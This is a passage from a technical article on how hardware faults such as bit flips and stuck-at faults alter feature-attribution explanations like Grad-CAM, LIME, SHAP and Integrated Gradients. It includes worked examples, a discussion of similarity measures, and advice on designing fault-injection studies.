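The bound is proportional to $\beta$, so it goes to infinity as $\beta$ grows and the substitute approaches the ReLU. The theorem covers movements of the input along a surface of constant output, not changes to the weights, but weight errors can push neurons across the same kinks.

Their remedy is to compute the explanation on a smoothed copy of the network, which would also help in this example. With $\beta = 0.1$, the fault moves the attribution from about (87.5, −40) to (93.5, −45), so the first score shifts by 6 instead of 102. But (87.5, −40) is far from the healthy model's unsmoothed attribution of (40, 8). The smoothed explanation is steadier partly because it describes a different function from the original network's.

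This fault barely changes the Shapley values. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, they go from (90, −42) in the healthy model to (91.5, −42.5) in the faulty one. The calculation includes a run on the first feature alone, where the extra neuron is on even without the fault, so the result changes little when the fault also switches it on at (1, 1).

Another fault can have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues illustrate bit flips with a small network with 4-bit weights, in which the first hidden neuron and the score for class 1 are

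$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.7x_1 - 0.3x_2), \qquad y_1 = -h_1$$

At (1, 1), the neuron is off and $y_1$ is 0. In the paper's example, a sign flip in an output weight changes the predicted class. If the sign flip instead affects the weight −0.3, that weight becomes 0.5. The neuron's input at (1, 1) is then −0.2, so the neuron stays off and both class scores are unchanged. Gradient × input for $y_1$ is (0, 0) with or without the fault, and so is Integrated Gradients from the baseline (0, 0).

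When a Shapley calculation or LIME removes the first feature, the neuron's input becomes 0.5. The neuron switches on and $y_1$ drops to −0.5. The Shapley values for $y_1$ change from (0, 0) to (0.25, −0.25), although the fault has no effect on the model's output for the input the user asked about.

### A corrupted channel in Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of a convolutional layer, each with its own weight $\alpha_k$. The effect of a corrupted map is easiest to follow in a common type of image network that averages each of its final feature maps over all positions and computes the class scores as weighted sums of these averages. Suppose that a fault adds an error $E_{ij}$ at each position of channel $c$. Before the final ReLU, the heatmap and the class score change by

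$$\Delta L_{ij} = \alpha_c E_{ij}, \qquad \Delta f = \alpha_c \sum_{i,j} E_{ij}$$

The heatmap contains the error at every position, but the class score uses the channel's average, so it depends only on the sum of the errors. If a fault swaps two rows of the channel, the errors add up to zero. Every class score then stays exactly the same, while part of the bright area moves up or down the picture. In the eye clinic, the heatmap could highlight healthy tissue even though the fault has not changed the grade or its confidence.

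An error can also be missing from the heatmap. Where the map is already zero and $\alpha_c E_{ij}$ is negative, the ReLU sets the result to zero, so the map doesn't change even though the class score falls. A sign flip in the output weight of channel $c$ makes the whole channel count against the class, and regions that only this channel supported vanish from the map. Software often scales a heatmap so that its highest value has full brightness, so a single cell near $10^{38}$ makes everything else look black.

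In this type of network, a corrupted channel doesn't affect the weights $\alpha_k$ of the other channels. But if there are more layers with ReLUs between the channel and the score, the corrupted values can switch neurons in those layers on or off. That changes the gradients that reach the intact channels, and therefore their weights.

A fault in the backward pass doesn't affect the prediction, because the forward pass has already made it. But the fault can make one $\alpha_k$ wrong, which brightens or darkens the heatmap wherever channel $k$ is active. In the two-feature model, if the forward pass reads $w_2$ correctly as 8 and the backward pass reads it as 72, the score is the correct 48 but the attribution is (40, 72). For a linear model without a bias, the attribution should add up to the score. Here it adds up to 112, so checking the sum would reveal the fault.

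### A corrupted run in LIME and Shapley estimates

LIME and the Shapley methods work only from the outputs of model runs, so a transient fault has to affect one of those outputs or the calculation that combines them to change an attribution. Without a fault, the two-feature model gives these outputs for the four possible copies of the input (1, 1): 48 for the complete input, 40 for the first feature alone, 8 for the second alone and 0 for neither. If LIME uses all four copies with equal weights, its linear fit matches these outputs exactly and returns (40, 8).

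If a transient fault flips the bit worth 64 in the result computed with only the first feature present, 40 becomes 104. LIME's fit and the Shapley formula then both return (72, −24). The second feature seems to count against class A, even though the model's weights and prediction are correct.

LIME's scores are a linear function of the outputs (for a fixed set of copies and without a penalty on complexity), so doubling the error in an output doubles the resulting error in the scores. The corrupted output also worsens the fit. LIME's linear model matched the healthy outputs exactly, but the new one misses each of the four outputs by 16. A poor fit could warn a user of the fault, but LIME usually fits real networks imperfectly anyway because they aren't linear. A permanent fault gives no such warning. With $w_2$ stuck at 72, the four outputs are 112, 40, 72 and 0, and LIME fits them exactly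 with scores of (40, 72).

For exact Shapley values, an error $e$ in the run on a set $S$ of features raises the scores of the features in the set and lowers the others. If $S$ has $k$ of the $d$ features, with $k$ between 1 and $d-1$, the changes are

$$\Delta\phi_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(k-1)!\,(d-k)!}{d!}\; e & \text{if } i \in S \\[2ex] -\dfrac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}\; e & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

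These changes add up to zero. In the example, the first score rises by 32 and the second falls by 32, so the total is still 48. A user who compares the total with the model's output will find that they match.

Kernel SHAP behaves the same way even when it samples only some of the sets. Sarpong and Commey explain that its regression treats the run with all features and the run with none as fixed constraints, so the scores must add up to the difference between those two outputs. An error in any other run can only change how the regression divides that total. If the fault hits the run on the complete input, the total is also wrong. With a result of 112 instead of 48, each of the two scores rises by 32, to (72, 40). Software that kept the original prediction could then detect that the scores add up to 112, while the prediction was 48.

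### What completeness implies on faulty hardware

Integrated Gradients has the same property, completeness. The proof, which Sarpong and Commey set out for any differentiable model, works equally well for the faulty model $\tilde f$. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the faulty model's output at a point on the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$g(\alpha) = \tilde f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

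By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ is

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 turns each term on the right into the Integrated Gradients score $\tilde\phi_i$ of one feature. On the left it gives $g(1) - g(0)$, so

$$\sum_i \tilde\phi_i = \tilde f(x) - \tilde f(x')$$

The proof requires $\tilde f$ to be differentiable along the line, with an integrable gradient. The kinks of a ReLU network don't invalidate the proof, because they normally take up no length on the line. The proof does not require $\tilde f$ to have the weights that training produced.

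An explanation computed under a permanent fault in a stored weight therefore looks internally consistent. With $w_2 = 72$ and the baseline (0, 0), the scores are (40, 72) and add up to 112, which is the faulty model's output minus 0. With $b = -128$, the scores are (40, 8) and their sum of 48 equals −80 − (−128). Both explanations pass the completeness check. Sarpong and Commey call this check trivial for methods that satisfy completeness by definition, and passing it is very little evidence that the model has no stored fault.

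Subtracting the same equation for the intended model $f$ gives the total effect of the fault on the scores:

$$\sum_i (\tilde\phi_i - \phi_i) = \big[\tilde f(x) - f(x)\big] - \big[\tilde f(x') - f(x')\big]$$

If the fault changes neither output, any increase in some features' attributions must be matched by an equal total decrease in the others', but the equation doesn't limit how large these changes can be. In Zhang and colleagues' network, where the Shapley values obey the same equation, one feature's attribution rose by 0.25 and the other's fell by 0.25.

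The proof also assumes that the backward pass computes the true gradient of the function that the forward pass computed. This is still true if a stored weight is wrong, because both passes read the same weight, but it may not be true if a multiplier is defective, because the two passes send it different numbers. The scores may then not add up to the expected total.

A transient fault can also make the sum of the attributions differ from the prediction. If a fault changes only the prediction, raising it from 48 to 112, an explanation computed later on healthy hardware will add up to 48. Comparing that sum with the recorded prediction reveals the mismatch, but comparing it with a fresh model run does not, because both values are 48.

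A fault in one step of the explainer is harder to spot. Suppose Integrated Gradients takes 50 steps and reads $w_2$ as 72 in one of them. The second score becomes 8 + 64/50 = 9.28, and the sum is 2.7% too high. A user who accepts the 5% tolerance of Sundararajan and colleagues would assume the approximation caused the discrepancy.

### Chosen explanations with unchanged outputs

The class alone, then, says little about the explanation. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that a model's full numerical outputs on realistic data say little more. Their theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface $S$ with far fewer dimensions, $d$, than the space of all possible inputs, which has $D$. Photographs are a typical example, since almost all random combinations of pixels look like noise. The model $g$ must be smooth with bounded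 derivatives. Under these conditions, for any target explanation $h^t$, another model $\tilde g$ exists such that

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{\tilde g}(x)_i - h^t(x)_i\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D} \quad \text{for all } x \text{ in } S$$

where $h_{\tilde g}(x)$ is the explanation of $\tilde g$, and both explanations are scaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in size. For pictures of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, Anders and colleagues used 30 dimensions to approximate the surface. If that were the true number, the mean squared error would be at most 0.04.

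The model's outputs on the data determine its slope along the surface, but not in directions that lead away from it. Anders and colleagues show that one can extend the model from the surface to the whole space with any smooth choice of slopes in those other directions. They set these slopes to match the target. Only the $d$ directions along the surface can then differ from the target, and each adds at most 1 to the sum of squares, so dividing the sum by $D$ gives at most $d/D$.

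The result is proved for the plain gradient, gradient × input and a stabilised form of LRP in ReLU networks. The proof for LRP relies on its equivalence to gradient × input, which, according to Sarpong and Commey, holds only in networks without biases. For Integrated Gradients, the evidence comes from experiments that trained networks to show a chosen heatmap.

If the data lie on a flat surface and the model is linear, the altered model is easy to write down. Suppose the two features of the running example are equal in all realistic data, so every input lies on the line $x_1 = x_2$. The score is then $(w_1 + w_2)x_1 + b$, which depends on the weights only through their sum. Weights of 8 and 40 give the same output as 40 and 8 for every such input, but swapping them reverses the attribution at (1, 1).

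Two bit flips make this change. One clears the bit worth 32 in $w_1$, and the other sets the corresponding bit in $w_2$. No single flip can do it, since each changes either the sum of the weights or the bias. Of the 276 possible pairs of flips, only this one leaves all outputs on the line unchanged, so two random flips would produce it less than once in 200 times.

The theorem doesn't show that random faults are likely to produce misleading explanations with unchanged outputs, mainly because it establishes only that a suitable function exists. A network with the same architecture may be unable to compute that function, or may need weights far from the original ones. Anders and colleagues had to retrain their image networks to approximate such functions. A bit flip can produce only a small, fixed set of models, and a random flip isn't chosen to preserve the outputs or match a target explanation.

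The chance isn't always zero, however. If the second feature is 0 in all realistic data, any flip in $w_2$ changes the gradient but none of the outputs on that data. Corner pixels in pictures of handwritten digits are almost always black, so a flip in one of a network's weights on such a pixel would rarely affect the output, and it would change the gradient for that pixel only. Gradient × input would still give the pixel a score of 0 if the software stores black as 0, but LIME could show the error if it replaced missing parts of the picture with grey.

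Finding out how likely such explanations are would require counting them across actual faults. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) reports a similar count for accuracy, made by flipping each bit of a model's parameters and measuring how many validation images the model then got wrong. Adding an explainer to that procedure would take a lot of computation. An 8-bit network with a million weights has eight million possible single-bit flips, and explaining one photograph under each of them with LIME's 5,000 copies would take 40 billion model runs. A random sample of faults, like the one Ruospo and colleagues used for predictions, would take far fewer runs and could still give an estimate.

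## Telling a changed explanation from a changed prediction

Suppose a research team injects 1,000 faults into the eye clinic's network, one at a time, and explains the network's prediction for a photograph with and without each fault. The results below are invented for illustration.

| Predicted class | Faults | Shifted explanations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Changed | 100 | 80 | 80% |
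| All | 1,000 | 170 | 17% |

The 17% includes two kinds of event. If the grade stays "mild", both heatmaps explain the same grade, so a difference between them means the fault altered the explanation. If the fault changes the grade from "mild" to "severe" and the software explains whatever class the network predicts, the heatmaps explain different grades and would probably differ even on healthy hardware. Most of the 80 shifts therefore add little information beyond the wrong grade itself.

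The raw rate therefore rises and falls with the number of wrong predictions. If 300 of the 1,000 faults on a second chip changed the class, and the rates within each group stayed at 10% and 80%, the total would be 70 + 240 = 310 shifts, or 31%. A reader who saw only the raw rates would think that explanations on the second chip were almost twice as fragile, although only the predictions are worse. A fault can change the class, the attribution, both or neither, so researchers have to count these outcomes separately.

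### Conditioning on unchanged predictions

The usual remedy is to compare explanations only where the predicted class stayed the same. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, did this for altered pictures, not for faulty hardware. They took about 70,000 pictures from three collections and altered each in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. Four image networks classified the originals and the altered copies. The researchers compared a network's explanations for an original and its altered copy only if the network gave both the same top class. The explanations came from Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a SHAP variant that uses gradients), Grad-CAM and LIME.

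Most pairs failed this test. On average, 34.5% of pairs kept their class under noise and 30.9% under rotation, but only 1.0% under compression, 0.8% under brightening and 0.1% under the shift. Without the filter, the average for shifted pictures would have come almost entirely from explanations of different classes.

The exact percentages are doubtful because they contradict other figures in the same paper. The highest rates for any network and collection are 94.4% under noise, 88.1% under rotation, 11.7% under compression, 9.0% under brightening and 0.6% under the shift. No collection could average more than 41% across these, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report 63.3% for ImageNet, the largest of the three. They also state that every combination of conditions kept at least 553 pairs, but 0.6% of ImageNet's 40,000 pictures is only 240. Some of the class changes probably also happened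 because the networks were poorly matched to the pictures. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar didn't fine-tune the networks, and they enlarged one collection's pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) had already used this condition in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, which defines stability only over altered inputs with the same predicted label. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also report the share of pairs that met the condition, and a fault-injection study could do the same. In the invented campaign, that share is 90%.

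Stability scores measured by varying the input don't carry over to hardware faults. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes stability, where the model is fixed and the input varies, from robustness, where the input is fixed and the function or the explainer's settings change slightly. Hardware faults fall under robustness, although the change they cause may not be slight. Heatmaps are also easier to compare after a fault than after the input image is rotated. A good heatmap should rotate with the image, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts that rotation as a difference. A hardware fault doesn't move the image, so this problem doesn't arise.

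### Measures of similarity

Whether an explanation has "shifted" depends on how the team compares two attributions $a$ and $b$. **Spearman's rank correlation** replaces each score by its rank and measures how well the two orders agree. For $d$ features without ties, where $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the ranks of feature $i$ in the two attributions,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

This is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. **Cosine similarity** treats the attributions as arrows and measures the angle between them:

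$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

**Top-k overlap** compares only the $k$ highest-scoring features in each of two explanations. The Jaccard version divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one.

The table compares a healthy attribution of (50, 30, 3, 2, 1) with five altered versions. The ranks and the top two entries are based on absolute value.

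| Change | Altered scores | Spearman | Cosine | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores doubled | (100, 60, 6, 4, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All signs reversed | (−50, −30, −3, −2, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Three smallest in reverse order | (50, 30, 1, 2, 3) | 0.6 | 0.999 | 1 |
| First and second swapped | (30, 50, 3, 2, 1) | 0.9 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Second and third swapped | (50, 3, 30, 2, 1) | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.33 |

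Spearman's correlation falls furthest for the third change, even though that change hardly matters to a user, because the measure gives the order of unimportant features the same weight as the order of important ones. Kendall's rank correlation, which counts the pairs of features that keep their order, falls even further for this change, to 0.4. In a heatmap with thousands of nearly black pixels, either correlation can mostly reflect the order of the background pixels. Cosine similarity depends mainly on the largest scores, and top-k overlap depends only on them. None of these measures detects the doubling. A plain distance between the attributions would detect it, but *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) points out that plain distances are a poor guide to changes in rank.

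The measures also give different results on real data. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, made small changes to records of network traffic and compared SHAP explanations from models that detect attacks. For an XGBoost model, the explanations were almost identical by cosine similarity (median 0.997), but the median overlap of the top five features was only 0.667, which means that one of the five had been replaced.

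For heatmaps, researchers often use the **structural similarity index** (SSIM). It compares two maps in small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \left(1 - \frac{(\mu_a - \mu_b)^2}{c_1 + \mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2}\right) \times \left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{a-b}^2}{c_2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is a map's mean brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{a-b}^2$ the variance of the difference between the two maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the denominators away from zero. If the software first scales each map to run from 0 to 1, SSIM can't detect a change in overall strength.

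Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, object that such comparisons work pixel by pixel, although two maps that highlight neighbouring pixels probably point to the same feature of a medical image. They propose a measure that compares regions instead. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that random, uncorrelated maps get very low SSIM values, so a low value can mean either that the model changed or that the explainer is noisy.

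Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report three measures and their average. On ImageNet, the results were as follows.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

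The averages are correct only if the second column already uses the paper's rescaled Spearman correlation, $(\rho + 1)/2$, where 0.5 means no relation. Converted to the ordinary scale, the correlation is 0.93 for Grad-CAM, but about 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and about 0.16 for LIME. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe LIME's ranking as comparatively well preserved, but a correlation of 0.16 hardly supports that.

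The overlap column is strict because it uses only the top 100 of each map's 150,528 values. When Grad-CAM starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers 3,072 of those values after enlargement, so the top 100 sit close to the heatmap's peak. If the peak moves slightly, the overlap can drop to zero even though the heatmap looks much the same to a doctor.

A hardware fault that flips an exponent bit can fill an attribution with infinities or undefined values, something altered pictures rarely cause. None of these measures gives a usable number for such an attribution, and cosine similarity is also undefined if every score is zero. The team should count these cases separately, since dropping them could remove the worst explanations from the results.

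### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn the average difference between explanations into a score between 0 and 1. If $E(x)$ is the explanation of an input, $E'(x)$ the explanation after some small change and $d$ a measure of difference, their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) is

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}, \qquad \Delta(x) = \text{average of } d\big(E(x), E'(x)\big)$$

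The index has separate versions for noisy inputs, duplicated features, changes in the data, changes over time and changes in the model. The last, ERI-M, compares explanations of the same input under two sets of model parameters, such as those from two stages of training. A bit flip in a weight also produces a second set of parameters, so ERI-M comes closer to measuring the effect of a hardware fault than the tests on altered inputs do.

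However, its definition doesn't require the predicted class to stay the same. If the team counts each shifted explanation in the invented campaign as a difference of 1 and every other as 0, the index is 1/1.17, or 0.85, for all faults and 1/1.10, or 0.91, for the prediction-preserving ones. The index also depends on the units of the scores. In the two-feature model, flipping the lowest bit of $w_2$ moves the attribution from (40, 8) to (40, 9), which is a distance of 1 and gives an index of 0.5. If the software divides all scores by 100, the same fault gives an index of 0.99. And because $\Delta$ is an average, one flipped exponent bit among 1,000 faults could bring the index close to zero, so a median or a count of shifts would be more informative.

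The published results for ERI-M are hard to interpret and a poor basis for choosing an explainer. On recordings of brain activity, random attributions had a drift $\Delta$ of 0.60, less than the 0.68 to 0.97 of Integrated Gradients, SHAP and two other standard methods. Random attributions also drifted less than all four on Norwegian electricity data. One reported drift for SHAP is −0.29, but a measure of difference can't be negative. The researchers' own method has zero drift by construction.

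Sengupta and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, because an explainer that always returned the same scores would get a perfect index but be useless. For hardware faults, reliability isn't even necessary if it means the explanation must stay the same, because a faithful explanation changes with the model. Agarwal and colleagues make the same argument about inputs. One of their measures divides the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the model's raw class scores, so a high value would identify faults that change the explanation but barely change those scores.

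### Controls for a fault-injection study

The team should measure re-run noise before injecting any fault. For LIME, this means explaining the same photograph many times on healthy hardware and recording how much the results differ. Suppose the team then counts an explanation as shifted if it differs by more than 95% of the healthy re-runs did. Even if none of the 900 prediction-preserving faults had any effect, about 45 would cross this threshold by chance, which is half of the 90 reported shifts. Using the same random samples with and without the fault removes this noise from each comparison, but the result then holds for only one set of samples, so the team should repeat the comparison with several. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for testing individual features by giving a confidence interval for each attribution score under random noise.

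Both explanations must also be for the same class. Otherwise a change of sign can count as a shift, as it would for the bias fault in the two-feature model. When a fault changes the predicted class, the team can explain the original class on both the healthy and the faulty model, then do the same for the new class. Some of the 80 shifts in the invented campaign might disappear when compared this way.

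A model's confidence can change a lot while the predicted class stays the same. If a fault lowers the probability of "mild" from 0.95 to 0.55, the pair still passes the filter of Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, who list this among their study's limits. Tolay accepted a pair only if the class was the same and the model's confidence moved by at most 0.05. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, require the raw score of the predicted class to stay close, because otherwise a test of the explainer partly measures weaknesses of the network. In one of their examples, about half the noisy copies of a picture changed class when the noise was at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85% did when it was at most 0.06. A hardware study could report the rate of shifts at several tolerances. It should also record raw scores as well as probabilities, because a probability close to 1 barely moves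 even when the raw score changes a lot.

Each input needs to be checked separately because predictions can change while overall accuracy stays the same. In a test on 1,000 photographs, a fault might make 30 correct grades wrong and 30 wrong grades correct. Accuracy would not change, but up to 60 explanations would now concern a different class. Averaging attributions over photographs or models can also hide changes. Black and colleagues found that models that agreed on a prediction sometimes assigned attributions with opposite signs to the same feature, which cancel out when averaged.

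For a decision tree, Tolay found a median cosine similarity of 0.9998 over all pairs, which hid lower similarity for attacks. When he averaged the pairs within each traffic record and then averaged across records, the mean was 0.954 overall, 0.999 for harmless traffic and 0.909 for attacks. He estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole records, because several altered copies of one record aren't independent evidence. Likewise, 1,000 faults tested on 100 photographs give 100,000 pairs but far fewer independent observations.

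Finally, the team should test whether each explanation is faithful, and to which model. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes the idea behind such tests, which is that altering important features should alter the prediction accordingly. In the two-feature model with $w_2$ stuck at 72, the attribution is (40, 72). Setting each feature to 0 in turn lowers the faulty model's score by 40 and 72, and the intended model's score by 40 and 8. The explanation is therefore faithful to the faulty model but not to the intended model, which is the one that passed its tests. If the fault had hit only the backward pass, the attribution would again be (40, 72), but the intended model would have made the prediction, so the explanation would not be faithful to the model that made it. A similarity measure gives the same result in both cases. The team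 can run both models in simulation, but a clinic that has only the faulty machine can't test the explanation on the intended model.

### What the conditioned rate leaves out

Counting only the cases where the grade stayed the same discards the faults that did the most visible damage, so the remaining faults are probably milder than average. It also tends to discard borderline photographs, because a fault changes the grade more easily when the top two grades have close scores. A specialist may want explanations most for these photographs. The conditioned rate of 10% is therefore the chance that an explanation shifts given that the fault left the grade unchanged, not the chance that a random fault shifts it.

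The selection also makes the conditioned rate unsuitable for comparing two chips. Suppose a protection circuit keeps the class unchanged for 50 of the 100 faults that used to change it, but 40 of those 50 still shift the explanation. The circuit halves the number of wrong grades and leaves the total number of shifts at 170, but the conditioned rate rises from 10% to 13.7% (130/950), making the protected chip look worse.

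Publishing all four counts avoids this problem, because readers can then compute the rate that fits their question. A specialist who sees an unchanged grade would use 90/900, or 10%. A chip designer who wants to know how many faults damage only the explanation would use 90/1,000, or 9%. Someone who relies on wrong grades to reveal faults would use 90/170, or 53%, which is the share of shifted explanations that came without a change of grade. Estimating the risk in a real clinic from any of these rates would also require knowing how often faults occur there and how closely the injected faults resemble them.

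## Experiments that inject faults and examine explanations

To measure how often hardware faults change a model's explanations, researchers could inject faults and compare its attributions with and without them. Nine searches in October 2026, six of preprints and three of the wider web, found no study that did this. The searches paired bit flips, stuck-at faults and soft errors (transient faults, typically from radiation) with saliency maps, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME. They didn't separately cover radiation tests, lowered supply voltages or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) under faults, and they could also have missed a study that uses other keywords. The closest experiments either didn't involve hardware faults or didn't compute attributions.

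### The nearest experiments

Shafik, Wheeldon and Yakovlev (2020), in *Explainability and Dependability Analysis of Learning Automata based AI Hardware*, put a hardware fault into a Tsetlin machine, whose reasoning people can read directly. It classifies with logical rules instead of weighted sums. Each rule, or clause, joins some of the inputs and their negations with "and", and the clauses vote on the class. Within a clause, every input and every negation has a small counter, called an automaton, that determines whether the clause includes it. The automata in this experiment had six states, of which 1 to 3 mean "exclude" and 4 to 6 mean "include". Training moves each automaton one state at a time.

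Shafik and colleagues simulated the circuit of a machine that had to learn XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They fixed the lowest bit of one automaton's three-bit counter at 1, so the counter could hold only the odd states 1, 3 and 5. It started at 3. A step to 4 (binary 100) came out as 5 (101), and a step to 6 (110) came out as 7 (111). Because 7 is not a valid state, the circuit sent the counter back to 1, where it stayed, and the clause left out a condition that the fault-free machine includes. With four clauses, the faulty machine never got more than three of XOR's four input pairs right (75% accuracy).

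The conditions in a clause are the machine's built-in explanation of its decision, so here a hardware fault did change an explanation. However, the fault was present during training and caused the machine to learn a different rule, whereas in the eye clinic the fault hits a network whose weights are already fixed. Shafik and colleagues also computed no attributions. They measured which states the automata could reach and treated that as a measure of explainability.

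Accuracy returned to 100% with at least eight clauses, or eight states per automaton, and the paper describes the fault as fully masked in those cases. But it reports only accuracy and training time for the larger machines, so we don't know whether their clauses contained the same conditions as in a fault-free machine.

Chamarthi and Edara (2026), in *FaultXAI*, studied "explanation drift" by injecting faults into a model's input rather than its hardware. They corrupted electrocardiograms with random noise, a slow wander of the trace, a missing lead (one of the recorded channels) or a missing stretch of signal, then compared Integrated Gradients attributions for the clean and corrupted recordings. They used two collections of recordings, one with 21,837 records, and repeated the experiments with five random seeds. According to the conference abstract, the correlation between explanations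 could fall below 0.7 while accuracy stayed above 85%.

The experiment corrupted neither the network nor the computer, so both attributions describe the intended model. Some of the drift also comes from the attribution method. If a missing lead is recorded as 0 and the baseline is 0, Integrated Gradients gives every point on that lead a score of 0, whatever the network computes. A flipped weight doesn't change the input, so it can't cause this kind of drift. An accuracy above 85% also doesn't show that each recording kept its predicted class.

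A few other papers use the same vocabulary for different purposes. *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023) includes heatmaps that look like saliency maps, with pictures divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch's value is the accuracy the network gains, over many pictures, when that patch is protected from bit errors. The vulnerable patches lie near the centre, where the objects usually are, in ResNets (a common family of image networks), but are scattered in vision transformers. These maps show where errors reduce accuracy, but they don't explain the prediction for any one picture.

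Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, detect silent data corruption from shifts in the activations of as few as two hidden layers, with up to about 96% precision and 98% recall. Their detector is simple enough for a person to follow, but it explains the alarm rather than the model's predictions. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies SHAP to software bugs. In six of seven buggy programs, the true cause was among SHAP's top five features. *Fault-Tolerant Low-Precision DNNs using Explainable AI* (2021) combines explanations with a fault-injection framework to make networks more robust. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* also uses explanations for this purpose, applying LRP to avoid tripling a whole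 network, which would take 200% more hardware.

### How a fault-injection campaign works

Many experiments inject real hardware faults, or close imitations of them, and most follow the same procedure. Ruospo and colleagues describe it for stuck-at faults in weights. They first list the possible faults, each defined by a layer, a connection in that layer, a bit of its weight and the value at which the bit is stuck. They run the healthy network on a set of test images and store the results, known as the golden prediction. Then, for each fault, they corrupt the bit, run all the images again, compare the results with the stored ones and restore the bit. To test more faults, they used only 37 images of handwritten digits.

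Laboratories use this comparison to assign each fault to an outcome class, but they define the classes differently. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) calls a fault masked if the model's confidences match the fault-free ones, safe if only the confidences differ, and critical if the prediction changes. Crashes and hangs form a fourth class.

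Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, classify each fault by its combined effect on 500 images. "Low degradation" means that only confidences changed, "medium degradation" that 1 to 50 images changed class, and "strong degradation" that more than 50 did. A medium-degradation fault therefore leaves the predicted class of at least 450 images unchanged, but the explanations for those images could have shifted.

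To include explanations, a team would also store attributions from the golden run and recompute them under each fault, using the controls for class and re-run noise already described.

### Where the fault goes in

A team can corrupt the computation at several levels, from the network's numbers down to the chip.

| Level | What the team corrupts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Stored weights or the outputs of layers | Ignores how the chip carries out the work |
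| Instructions | Registers and operands while the program runs | Reaches only what instructions use |
| Circuit description | Signals in a simulated chip | Slow, and needs the chip's design |
| Real device | The chip itself, by radiation or by altering its configuration | Expensive, or limited to reprogrammable chips |

Researchers most often inject faults in software because it is quick and needs no special equipment. But the usual software fault, one flipped bit in one number, poorly represents what goes wrong in a GPU. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a production-class GPU down to its logic gates, for more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips were a minority of the corruptions. The others included infinities, undefined values and numbers that became zero, and the errors recurred at regular intervals that matched the groups of threads the GPU runs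 together. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) draws on earlier beam experiments and circuit simulations, and injects faults into a GPU's assembly instructions. It describes the resulting errors as a wrong element, row or block in the output of a matrix multiplication. A wrong row could alter a strip of a Grad-CAM heatmap, whereas one wrong number in a feature map directly alters a single cell.

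Esposito and colleagues tested whether the level at which faults are injected changes the conclusions. They used three image networks and three software protections (Ranger, Swap ReLU6 and Adaptive Clipper) that limit neuron outputs to a plausible range. At the software level, they flipped bits in weights and neuron outputs. At the instruction level, they injected stuck-at faults into the registers and arithmetic units of a GPU. To make the comparison fair, they counted how often each stuck-at fault altered a bit, then flipped bits in software at similar rates. At the highest error rate, about one bit in 100,000, ResNet18 had the following accuracies.

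| Version of ResNet18 | Bit flips in weights | Stuck-at faults in arithmetic units |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 30.7% | 67.3% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 30.6% | 71.7% |
| Ranger | 43.9% | 42.5% |

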